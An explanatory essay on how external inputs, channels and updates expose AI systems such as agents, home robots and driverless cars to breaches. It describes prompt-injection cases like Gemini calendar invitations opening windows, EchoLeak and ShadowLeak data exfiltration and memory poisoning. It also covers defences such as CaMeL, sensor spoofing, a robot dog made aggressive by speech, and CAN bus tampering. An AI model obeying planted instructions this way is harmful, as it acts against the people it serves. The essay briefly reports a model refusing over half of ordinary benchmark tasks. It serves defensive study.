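# How external inputs and updates expose AI systems to breaches that make them malfunction or change their features

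## What makes a connected AI system open to attack

A connected AI system is a product or program that uses artificial intelligence and keeps exchanging data with its surroundings after its owner starts using it. Examples include driverless cars, drones, home robots and software assistants that read a person's email. These systems need camera images, map data, commands from a phone and occasional software updates. A channel is any route by which data, signals, code or hardware reaches such a system from outside. A breach occurs when someone gains access to the system, or influence over it, without authorisation.

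### Openness and vulnerability

In March 2018 the European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to consider whether Europe's compensation rules could cope with damage from products of this kind. The part of the group that dealt with new technologies studied driverless cars, smart homes, drones, healthcare applications, blockchains and automated decisions in finance and elsewhere. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), lists seven characteristics that make digital products difficult for the law to handle: complexity, opacity, openness, autonomy, predictability (or the lack of it), data-drivenness and vulnerability.

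The group considered products open if they "are not completed once put into circulation". Their makers keep changing them through updates and upgrades, and they often need other systems or data sources to work. They therefore have to accept input through "some hardware plug" or a wireless connection. The group argued that the features that let in updates and outside information also make these products vulnerable to breaches, which may cause a system to malfunction or "modify its features in a way more likely to cause harm".

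When a product depends on outside input, its maker builds a channel to receive it. An attacker can use the same channel to send something that stops the product or changes it. The group set this out in three sentences and cited no incident, which is fair in a report on law, but the technical evidence has to come from elsewhere. The group's account also needs more detail on how an attack succeeds. The channel only lets an attacker try, and getting further takes something else, such as a programming error behind the channel, a stolen password, or an input that the AI handles badly.

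Closing every channel does not make a product safe either, because updates can repair faults as well as introduce them. When the group listed reasons why a driverless car might hit a tree, it included both a faulty software update and the owner's failure to install an update that would have prevented the crash.

### The parts a breach can reach

A hypothetical home robot tidies rooms and answers spoken requests. It runs a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and other software turns that text into movements. Some changes to the robot last only until its next answer. Others last for a session, a continuous period of use during which the robot keeps a running record of the conversation. The rest last until someone repairs the robot.

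| Part | What a breach changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The camera or microphone picks up a false signal, or none | One response, or as long as the interference goes on |
| Model input | The text, images or readings that the model receives with a request | One response, or the session if the text stays in the conversation |
| Stored instructions and memory | The maker's standing orders, or notes from earlier sessions | Until someone finds and removes the entry |
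| Settings | Speed limits, permissions, the address of a trusted server | Until someone resets them |
| Code | Programs, and firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) | Until a clean reinstallation, or a restart if the code sits only in working memory |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output | Until someone replaces the model file |
| Actuators | The motors that drive the wheels and arms | One movement, or the session if the attacker keeps control |

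Physical damage to a sensor or a motor lasts until repair too, whatever caused it.

Two recent surveys of agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a command line as well as answering questions, support the view that an attack's duration matters. One of them, *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), finds that an injected instruction can affect an agent for a session, a false entry in memory for as long as the memory lasts, and a compromised supplier for as long as the update channel lasts. *SoK* also lists the components whose compromise undermines the security of everything else, starting with the model's weights and the maker's standing instructions, followed by the software that confines the agent's tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the system that indexes private documents. Changes to most of these components last beyond the session.

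A short-lived change can also become a lasting one. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, described how a document that an agent retrieves during a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Chu called this a production incident but named no product or victim, so it is safer to treat it as a possible scenario. Laboratory evidence does support the memory change. Chu cited MINJA, an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

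Chu sorted 116 papers into four classes by how long an attack works: a single call to the model, one session, several sessions, and a fourth class that includes tampering with weights and training data. Chu counted no benchmarks that test the last two classes. This seems to conflict with the collection itself, which includes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for hidden behaviours in a model's weights. Chu also sorted the papers alone, without a second reader. Still, researchers probably know much more about brief attacks than about lasting ones.

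The distinction between malfunction and feature modification depends partly on these durations. If somebody shines a bright light into the robot's camera and the robot stops or drives into a chair, it has malfunctioned, meaning it has failed to do what its maker built it to do. It recovers when the light goes away. If somebody raises the speed limit in its settings, the robot still starts up normally and tidies the room, but it hits things harder when it collides with them. This is a feature modification, a lasting change to what the system does. The owner may have no reason to suspect it because nothing has failed. Some breaches are both, such as when an attacker erases the firmware, which makes a lasting change and stops the robot.

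Data theft alone doesn't change anything in the robot. It can lead to malfunctions or changed features when the thief takes something that gives them a way in, such as a password, an access token, or the key the maker uses to approve updates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class data theft as an outcome, the thing an attacker is after, and gaining extra privileges as an enabler. But in attacks that affect a system's behaviour, the theft often comes first and enables the damage.

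### Measuring the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The idea came out of work on Windows. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing counted opportunities for attack rather than bugs. They used their own knowledge of Windows to choose and weight twenty features that attackers had often used, so the method was hard for anyone else to repeat on other software.

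Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the expert's list with a general rule. They look at the methods (pieces of program) through which data enters or leaves, at the channels that carry it, and at the untrusted data items, such as files, that the system reads or writes. Every item gets a ratio:

damage potential ÷ effort

For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges with which it runs, since an attacker who takes it over acquires them. For a channel it depends on what the protocol allows through, and for a data item on its type. Effort stands for the access rights that an attacker must first obtain. The ratios are then added up within each group, which gives three totals:

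(Σ over methods, Σ over channels, Σ over data items)

Manadhata and Wing keep the three apart and compare systems on each in turn.

They applied this to mail servers, file-transfer servers and business software, so using it for a robot goes a little beyond their work. All the scores below are invented. Before the maker adds a cloud link, the robot takes spoken commands and has a service port under a locked cover. After that, the owner can steer the robot from a phone, and the robot reads an online calendar and downloads updates.

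| Group | Item | Damage ÷ effort | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Voice-command handler | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Service routine, full control | 10 ÷ 5 | 2 | 2 |
| | Remote-command handler | 6 ÷ 2 | – | 3 |
| | Update installer, full control | 10 ÷ 5 | – | 2 |
| Channels | Microphone | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Service port | 4 ÷ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | Internet connection | 4 ÷ 2 | – | 2 |
| Data | Settings file | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 | 1 |
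| | Update file | 8 ÷ 4 | – | 2 |
| | Online calendar | 2 ÷ 1 | – | 2 |

The measurement rises from (4, 2, 1) to (9, 4, 5). It had to rise because the new version keeps every old entry and adds others. Manadhata and Wing prove that whenever a new version does this, any sequence of actions that could attack the old version also works on the new one, and at least one new sequence becomes possible. A maker can also increase the measurement without adding anything. If the service routine no longer requires a technician's login, and the effort drops from 5 to 1, the routine's ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the total for methods rises from 9 to 17.

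The measure's main omission is probability. A proper estimate of risk would multiply each ratio by the chance that the item has an exploitable flaw. Manadhata and Wing judged that chance too hard to estimate and set it to 1 throughout, as if every item had such a flaw. They make no assumptions about the attacker's skill or resources, and they exclude side channels, such as timing or power use, through which a system can leak information. They count only technical damage. The measure also gives a robot no credit for being able to receive future repairs, although it counts the update installer against the robot.

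Adding up the ratios can also mislead. A system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores worse than a system with a single entry point of ratio 999, though most people would rather own the first. Manadhata and Wing raise this example themselves and reply that one should compare only similar systems, where such extremes do not arise. That reply is somewhat weaker for robots linked to the cloud, because one server may reach every robot the maker has sold, and a score for a single robot does not account for this.

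There is some evidence that a larger attack surface goes with more security problems. Manadhata and Wing's measurements offer mild support, since they agreed with what people already believed about the programs. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) provides stronger evidence from a trial on Windows 8. It estimates the surface from stack traces, which record the functions running at a given moment, such as a crash. The estimated surface contained 48.4% of the program files and 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, though people may look harder for vulnerabilities near the surface. *Beyond the Attack Surface* objects that software is much more complicated than its surface, so one also has to ask how near a piece of code lies to an entry point and how easily an attacker could reach it from there.

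### How channels add up

Probability, which the attack-surface measure sets aside, allows a rough calculation of its own. Suppose that a product has n channels, that attackers breach each of them with probability p in a given year, and that the channels are independent, so that a breach of one makes a breach of another neither more nor less likely. A single channel gets through the year with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

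1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five channels independently has a 2% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5). With ten channels it is 18.3%. With five channels over ten years, if nothing else changes, it is nearly 64%. The 2% is illustrative, not measured, but the arithmetic shows how risks that look negligible one at a time add up in a product with many channels and a long life.

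The channels are often not independent, though. Two may share a password, a server or a piece of code, so that one flaw opens both. If each of the five channels has a 2% chance of being breached and all five are always breached together, the chance of at least one breach is only 2%. If no two breaches ever coincide, the chances add up to 10%. The true figure must lie between these two, and the 9.6% for independent channels is near the top. Sharing parts lowers the chance of at least one breach but raises the chance that every channel is breached.

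A first breach may also make later ones easier. Manadhata and Wing point out that an attacker who gains higher privileges can call more methods, including those that ordinary users cannot.

Defences carry over from one channel to another much less readily. Chu divides an agent into seven layers and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to a different one. The proof depends heavily on that confinement, and real attacks tend to cross layers, but in practice it is still true that better security on the robot's service port does not protect its calendar.

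### What AI adds

Nearly everything above would also apply to a connected thermostat with no AI. One difference with a language model is that its input can act as instructions.

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-written program hands a customer's name to a database as a value, and the database will never run it as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no such division. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. For a robot that runs on such a model, that text includes both the owner's request and a stranger's calendar invitation. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions that a stranger has planted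 in its input. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

This changes the robot's scores. Manadhata and Wing rate a data item by its type, because a file can contain executable code and some simpler kinds of entry cannot. For a language model, however, any text can work somewhat like code. David C equates the possible harm with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools that the model controls. If the robot's model can drive the wheels and arms, the calendar should have the same damage potential as the remote-command handler, 6 instead of 2. The total for data then rises from 5 to 9 without any new channel. None of this applies to a system such as a simple image classifier in a car, which follows no instructions, although a doctored image may still cause it to misread a scene.

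The other difference is that much of the system's behaviour is determined by its weights, which nobody can read as they would read code. In discussing opacity, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote that people can test what such a system does but can hardly understand why. It gave the example of a smoke detector that fails to go off. An inspector can see faulty wiring, but someone has to analyse the code to find a fault in the firmware. That analysis is harder still if the program has developed through machine learning on data collected since it began operating.

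Detecting that a breach has changed a model is therefore a separate task from understanding the change. An engineer can compare the robot's model file with the maker's original and establish within minutes that the numbers differ, but cannot tell from reading them that, for example, the robot will now ignore its speed limit. The engineer has to test how the model behaves, and the tests cover only inputs that somebody thought to try. They can therefore miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, comparing the files is also much less useful, because the numbers would have changed anyway.

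## Data the system takes in while it runs

A home robot that reads an online calendar can malfunction even if its code has no faults. A stranger can send an invitation with instructions in the title, which the robot's language model reads along with its other input and may follow. Similarly, someone with a laser or a radio transmitter can mislead a car by sending its sensors false signals, which they measure correctly. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations and from flaws that researchers disclosed without any sign that criminals had used them.

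### From a web page to a tool call

An agent works in a loop, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the record of what has happened, until the agent finishes the task or gives up. When someone asks an agent about a company archive, for example, a program called a retriever converts the question into a list of numbers, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. The model then produces text. If that text has the form of a tool call, such as a command with a file name, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the input for the next round.

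Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a coding assistant with web access and a command line. The user asks it to find a popular project and set it up. The agent picks one, downloads it and reads its instructions file, where an attacker has added a line telling AI assistants to fetch and run a certain program. The model's input now contains both that line and the user's request. If the model includes the attacker's instruction in its plan, the command line runs the program with the agent's permissions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that developers should treat the model as an untrusted author of code and check what it writes before anything runs it.

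Developers try to make models ignore commands in documents. They put markers around each part of the input to show where it came from, and they train the model to give the user's words priority. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, as David C's account implies, and the priority is a learned tendency. The model also can't shut out a document's words entirely, because it needs them to summarise the document. Instructions are often hard to separate from information, too. For example, "Please send the signed form to Anna by Friday" is information to report if the user wants a summary of the email, but a task to carry out if the user has asked the agent to deal with the inbox.

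### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tried this on Google's commercial Gemini assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using only their own accounts and surroundings. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The attacker planted text in the invitation's title, and the attack began when the victim asked an ordinary question, such as what was on that week.

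Google had separated the system's agents, which should have helped. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and assigned parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email and home devices. These agents could not start one another and did not share their working context, so the calendar agent could not open a window. But it had to report the week's events to the orchestrator, including their titles, one of which contained an instruction to wait until the user typed a common courtesy such as "thanks" and then call the home agent.

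In this way Nassi and colleagues switched on a boiler, turned on lights and opened windows. With other invitations they deleted appointments, streamed video of the user over Zoom and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They count fourteen attacks in all. One targets the assistant's long-term memory and relies on an earlier blog post. Another is a self-spreading email worm, which they present as something an attacker could build from the email theft. They rated ten of the attacks as high risk or worse, based on the possible harm and the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker would need. The ratings do not come from repeated trials, so the study shows that these attacks worked but gives little evidence of how reliably.

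The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers (programs that sort text into suspicious and harmless). It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

Nassi and colleagues proposed another check that seems more promising than the classifiers. The assistant would plan its actions twice, once with the outside data and once without, and ask the user to confirm if the plans differed. This doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. However, the assistant would also ask whenever outside data changed its plan for a good reason, and people who see many such questions tend to click yes.

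### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions about a company's emails and files. Unlike Gemini, which had tools for acting in the world, it could not send an email by itself, but researchers at the security company Aim Security still found a way to get data out of it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal files. Following instructions in the email, it puts an image in its answer whose web address contains the confidential details. The employee's program automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

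The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier checked for injected instructions but missed the email, which seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed an alternative way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request, so the researchers sent the data through that. Incomplete filters and overly broad approved lists are familiar problems in web security that engineers can fix properly, but it is less clear that anyone can fix the classifier.

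Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer, so it counts as a disclosed flaw rather than a real attack.

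In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a crafted email led the tool to search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's own servers, so the victim's employer might have had no trace of it in its network records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no evidence of a public campaign exploiting it.

### Instructions that reach memory

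The attacks on Gemini's home devices used only the current conversation. But the invitation stays in the calendar, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that it can trigger the attack again whenever the assistant retrieves it. A repeat isn't guaranteed, and deleting the event prevents it.

Attacks on saved memory are more serious. Gemini has a store called Saved Info, from which it draws facts and preferences in later conversations. Suppose a planted instruction leads the assistant to add an entry saying that the user wants to hear about a particular investment. The entry can outlast the document it came from, and it looks like the user's own preference rather than a stranger's text, so the model has more reason to follow it.

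Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe how a manipulated observation can contaminate a system's memory and alter its later plans, which it then carries out using tools with real privileges. A single false note in a home robot's memory that the owner likes the back door unlocked at night might be enough to make the robot unlock it. This is a feature modification, but an engineer who compares the robot's code and weights with the maker's originals will find no difference.

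One defence, which Nassi and colleagues suggest for Gemini, is to stop an assistant from writing to memory once it has used outside data in the session. Like their double run, this works without recognising the attack. It makes the assistant less convenient, because a user could no longer ask it to remember an address it had just found online.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and recorded 660 links between a specific attack and a safeguard proposed against it. Only 278 of those links, about 42%, came with a direct test. The review also found that attacks are often planted and activated at different times and in different components. An investigator who starts from the harmful action may therefore find nothing suspicious in the session where it took place.

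### How often injections succeed

An attack's success rate depends on the model, the attack text and the number of attempts, but published figures often omit the number of attempts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports some of the most recent figures. It adapts AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat while some of the data contains injected instructions. In the adapted version, an orchestrator delegates the work to two to four specialised agents.

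| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

The newer models resist injection far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's low injection rate probably reflects limited ability rather than resistance. It failed most ordinary tasks, and a model that can't carry out the user's instructions may also be unable to carry out the attacker's. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and these refusals could also have lowered its injection rate.

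Each percentage covers 949 cases. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal within each of the four settings gives the same number (40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7), so each pair appears to have been tried once. Zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, according to the 95% interval that Peters-Gill and colleagues give. They also warn that GPT-5.5 may have withstood only the attacks in this benchmark, since adaptive attackers in large trials have broken every leading model tested.

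Real attackers can try again, and each independent attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds, just as each independent channel does. If each email had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who sent a hundred would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. In November 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, reported results on a set of strong injection attacks from the testing company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. Evidently some targets failed early while others resisted every attempt. The model is a year old and its successors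 may well resist better, but the results show that a single-attempt rate is a poor measure of the risk to an inbox that anyone can write to.

### Training and filters

Developers can train the model to disregard instructions from low-authority sources, or they can change what it reads. They can filter out suspicious passages, mark or encode outside text so that its origin stands out (a technique called spotlighting), or repeat the user's request after the outside text. All of these are easy to add to an existing agent, but they depend on the model behaving as it did in training.

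Defences against injections can look better on one benchmark than on another. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change more as the agent works. Meta SecAlign, a model Meta trained to resist injections, let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and more than four times that share on the new tasks. Under attack, its completion rate on the user's own tasks fell from about 80% to 53.4%. Several other defences blocked nearly every attack on the new tasks, but largely by blocking legitimate work as well. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran five models under a range of defences and found large differences between models even without a defence, so a result for one combination of model and defence is weak evidence about another.

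The more serious problem is an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and related manipulation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests had shown attack success rates near zero for the majority. Baek and colleagues still found in 2026 that few evaluations of agents use adaptive attacks. A filter that stops a fixed list of attacks is useful because many attackers will only copy what is on the list, but its score doesn't predict how well it will stop someone with the time and motive to adapt.

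### Keeping a stranger's text away from decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that assumes some injections will always fool the model. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never any outside text. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A second, quarantined model extracts facts from emails and web pages but has no tools.

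*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives an example of a three-step plan: read the messages in a chat channel, find Bob's email address in them, and send a message to that address. An attacker who can write in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the plan is made before any messages are read, but can still plant a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and the labels carry over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. If the policy forbids sending messages to an address from an untrusted source, the call fails, however convincing the planted text was.

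This is a stronger kind of protection than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, but the attacker still has some influence. If the plan's next step depends on whether the calendar shows a holiday, an attacker can change that step by adding a false holiday. The quarantined model can also produce a false summary, which a user may act on.

Systems defended with CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later measurements by others mostly found larger losses. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a comparison by developers of a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629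 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The rival's developers had adapted CaMeL to their own test setup and had an interest in the result, so the 13.4 points are probably a better guide to what a capable model would lose.

Some of the loss seems avoidable. The planning model must write code to process a tool's output without seeing it, so it fails if nobody has documented the format. Other losses follow from the design. When a user says "do whatever this email asks", the email has to determine the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

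The protection also fails when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague after planting an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator safely treated the instruction as data. The orchestrator then put the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

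Under mild assumptions, every such hierarchy of agents provably has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. In a benchmark, the hierarchy let through 0.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sending instructions and data between agents in separate fields, with software that enforces the separation, stopped all the attacks but lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

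An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to protect, because the screen's layout determines where it clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to such agents. A fake cookie banner could still trick the agent into clicking. The defenders added a cross-check, in which one model examined the screenshot and another examined the page's underlying code, but it struggled to tell fake banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate work. A second attack, which manipulated the image's pixels, got past both models. The cross-check also raised total token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

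### False signals

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor can add points where there is nothing, or drown out the reflections from a real object so that the car does not detect it. For years researchers did this only at short range and with slow or stationary targets. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (Sato, Suzuki, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2025) describes equipment that finds a moving car's lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it. The researchers built this equipment and reached sensors from 110 metres away. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, they hid an object at least 96% of the time until the car was within 20 metres, roughly its braking distance. The attack also worked on newer sensors that give their pulses a recognisable pattern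 so they can reject foreign ones, though the researchers needed to know about the sensor's scan timing. This was an experiment, and no criminal use is on record.

Satellite navigation signals are easier to imitate, because they are very weak when they reach the ground and the civilian ones have traditionally carried no proof of origin. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and colleagues, 2014) describes a field test in which the researchers took control of a small helicopter drone's position estimate from more than half a kilometre away. The false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot flew it towards the ground.

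The natural defence is to compare sensors. A driverless car also estimates its position from lidar and from motion sensors, and it combines the estimates according to how uncertain each one is. In the simplest version with two sources, the weight of the satellite position is

w = σ_L² ÷ (σ_L² + σ_G²)

where σ_L is the uncertainty of the lidar position and σ_G that of the satellite position. Suppose that σ_G is half a metre. When the lidar matches its map well and σ_L is 5 centimetres, the satellite position has a weight of about 1%, and a false shift of 2 metres moves the car's estimate by 2 centimetres. On a featureless stretch where σ_L rises to 1 metre, the weight is 80% and the same false shift moves the estimate by 1.6 metres. These numbers are invented, but they show why an attacker would wait for the right moment.

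In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won, Chen and colleagues (2020) found this weakness in a production-grade driving system's positioning software. Their attack first tests the system with small false shifts in position. When the other sensors are uncertain enough, it increases the shift rapidly, and the software may then reject the correct lidar position as the outlier. On six recordings of real drives, the attack pushed the computed course off the road at least 97% of the time and into oncoming traffic at least 91.3% of the time. When the researchers had to choose the attack's settings in advance, the average success rate was still above 80%. They fed the false positions into the recordings rather than transmitting to a moving car, and a real attacker would also have to track the victim closely.

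Comparing sensors still helps, because it forces the attacker to wait for a weak moment or deceive several instruments at once. But the comparison is only as good as the most reliable source available at the time. A car that slows down when its sensors disagree is safer than one that always settles on a best guess.

### Signs, speech and the robot dog

A misleading sign can make an AI system malfunction even when its sensors work correctly, because a model that can read may treat the words as an instruction. A second camera would record the same words. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes work on such signs led by the computer scientists Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, who regard them as a form of prompt injection through the environment. *CHAI* by Burbano, Ortiz, Sun and colleagues (2025) gives the technical account. The researchers used one AI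 model to search for effective wording and tested the resulting signs on models that read images. The best success rates were 81.8% for a driving task, 68.1% for choosing where a drone should land and 95.5% for a drone that had to follow a particular object. These tests relied mainly on simulators and recorded images, although the researchers also tried printed signs on a small robotic vehicle.

Ignoring all written text would be a poor defence for a car, since drivers have to obey temporary speed limits and detours. The car could compare a sign with its map, but a genuine sign for new roadworks wouldn't be on the map either. CaMeL is also hard to apply here, because it requires a plan with every branch written out before the untrusted data arrives, and a machine in traffic or in a crowded room has to keep changing its plan in response to what is in front of it.

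A group called BT6 demonstrated the same weakness at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference, using a Unitree Go2 robot dog with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models. Antipov (2026) reported the demonstration for a Russian security news site in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* ("A hack? No, they just talked, and a Unitree robot dog attacked a person"). BT6 used only the robot's standard camera and microphone, without stealing passwords or changing the firmware.

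In one experiment, people near the robot spoke phrases that became part of the model's context, and the robot's behaviour could turn more aggressive. BT6 compared its actions before, during and after the speech. In another, the camera read a QR code telling the robot to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. Antipov writes that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after this, a more cautious claim than his headline. His report gives no distances or number of trials, so while the demonstration shows that a robot can respond to a stranger in this way, we can't tell how often it would.

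BT6 also described a failure in which the robot ignores, postpones or reinterprets later commands because of earlier input. This may matter more than the jump. If the operator's order to stop passes through the same model as a stranger's words, a single successful injection can also affect how the model handles that order, so a stop control needs a separate path. In the firmware, BT6 found a built-in skill named "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. An injection does more damage when the machine already has such functions that the model can call.

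Speech can also lead to changes that outlast the conversation. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, researchers described how they used a single spoken or typed sentence to bypass the restrictions on the AI agent inside a Unitree humanoid robot. From there they gained root privileges, the highest level of control over the robot's software. An attacker with root privileges can rewrite the robot's settings and programs directly, without having to prompt the model.

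## Physical ports and short-range radio

An attacker who can send messages on a machine's internal network does not need to trick its AI model. Messages on that network control the motors, brakes and settings, and many machines act on any message in the right format, whoever sent it. An attacker may reach the network through a diagnostic socket, a USB port, a charging plug or a Bluetooth radio with a range of tens of metres. In 2026, Tesla owners used a plug-in device on their own cars, and a security researcher published ways to take over two kinds of Unitree robot, one of them by Bluetooth.

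### How messages travel inside a car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, or control units, which run parts such as the brakes, steering and door locks. They exchange messages over the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, a pair of wires that many units share. Bosch developed it in the 1980s to replace many separate cables. A mechanic can usually reach the bus, directly or through another unit, from the diagnostic socket under the dashboard.

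A unit on the bus broadcasts each message to all the others, which use a number at the front, the identifier, to determine whether the message concerns them. The identifier indicates the content, such as wheel speed, but does not give the sender's or recipient's address. In classic CAN, a message carries at most eight bytes of data, followed by a checksum that lets receivers detect bits altered by electrical noise.

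The identifier also determines which message goes first. When two units start sending at the same moment, each compares every bit it sends with the bit on the wires. If one sends a 0 and the other a 1, the wires carry the 0. Suppose the brake unit sends the identifier 0101 and the radio sends 0110 (real identifiers have 11 or 29 bits). The first two bits match. At the third, the radio sends a 1, detects a 0 and stops, while the brake unit continues without delay. Lower numbers therefore have priority, so engineers assign them to urgent messages.

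All this works well if the maker chose every device on the bus. But anyone can compute the checksum, so it doesn't show who sent a message. If somebody adds a device that sends messages with the brake unit's identifier, the receiving units can't distinguish them from real ones. The device can also send the highest-priority identifier continuously, which blocks all other messages and makes the car malfunction.

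CAN's designers had reasons to leave out proof of a message's origin. The wires ran inside a locked car, and cars did not yet connect to the internet, mobile networks or phone apps. The eight bytes of data in a message also left little room for a proof, and control units had very little computing power.

Car thieves have exploited this trust. In 2023 the engineer Ken Tindell described how they reach the CAN wires behind a headlight of a Toyota RAV4, connect a device hidden in a portable speaker case, and unlock the car by sending false messages that a valid key is present.

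### Unlocking Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. Many countries have not approved it, but Tesla builds the same computer into every car, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. A software lock keeps FSD off where it lacks approval.

In April 2026, Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* described small modules, costing around €500, that bypass this regional lock and the check on the car's location. They look like USB sticks and plug into the CAN bus. Michal Gapinski, who develops software for running Android in Teslas, had earlier demonstrated that a device on the bus could unlock features through the infotainment system, the computer behind the car's screen. The modules don't need to supply driving software because the car already has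 it. This is a feature modification, since the car gains an ability that its maker had switched off and otherwise works as before.

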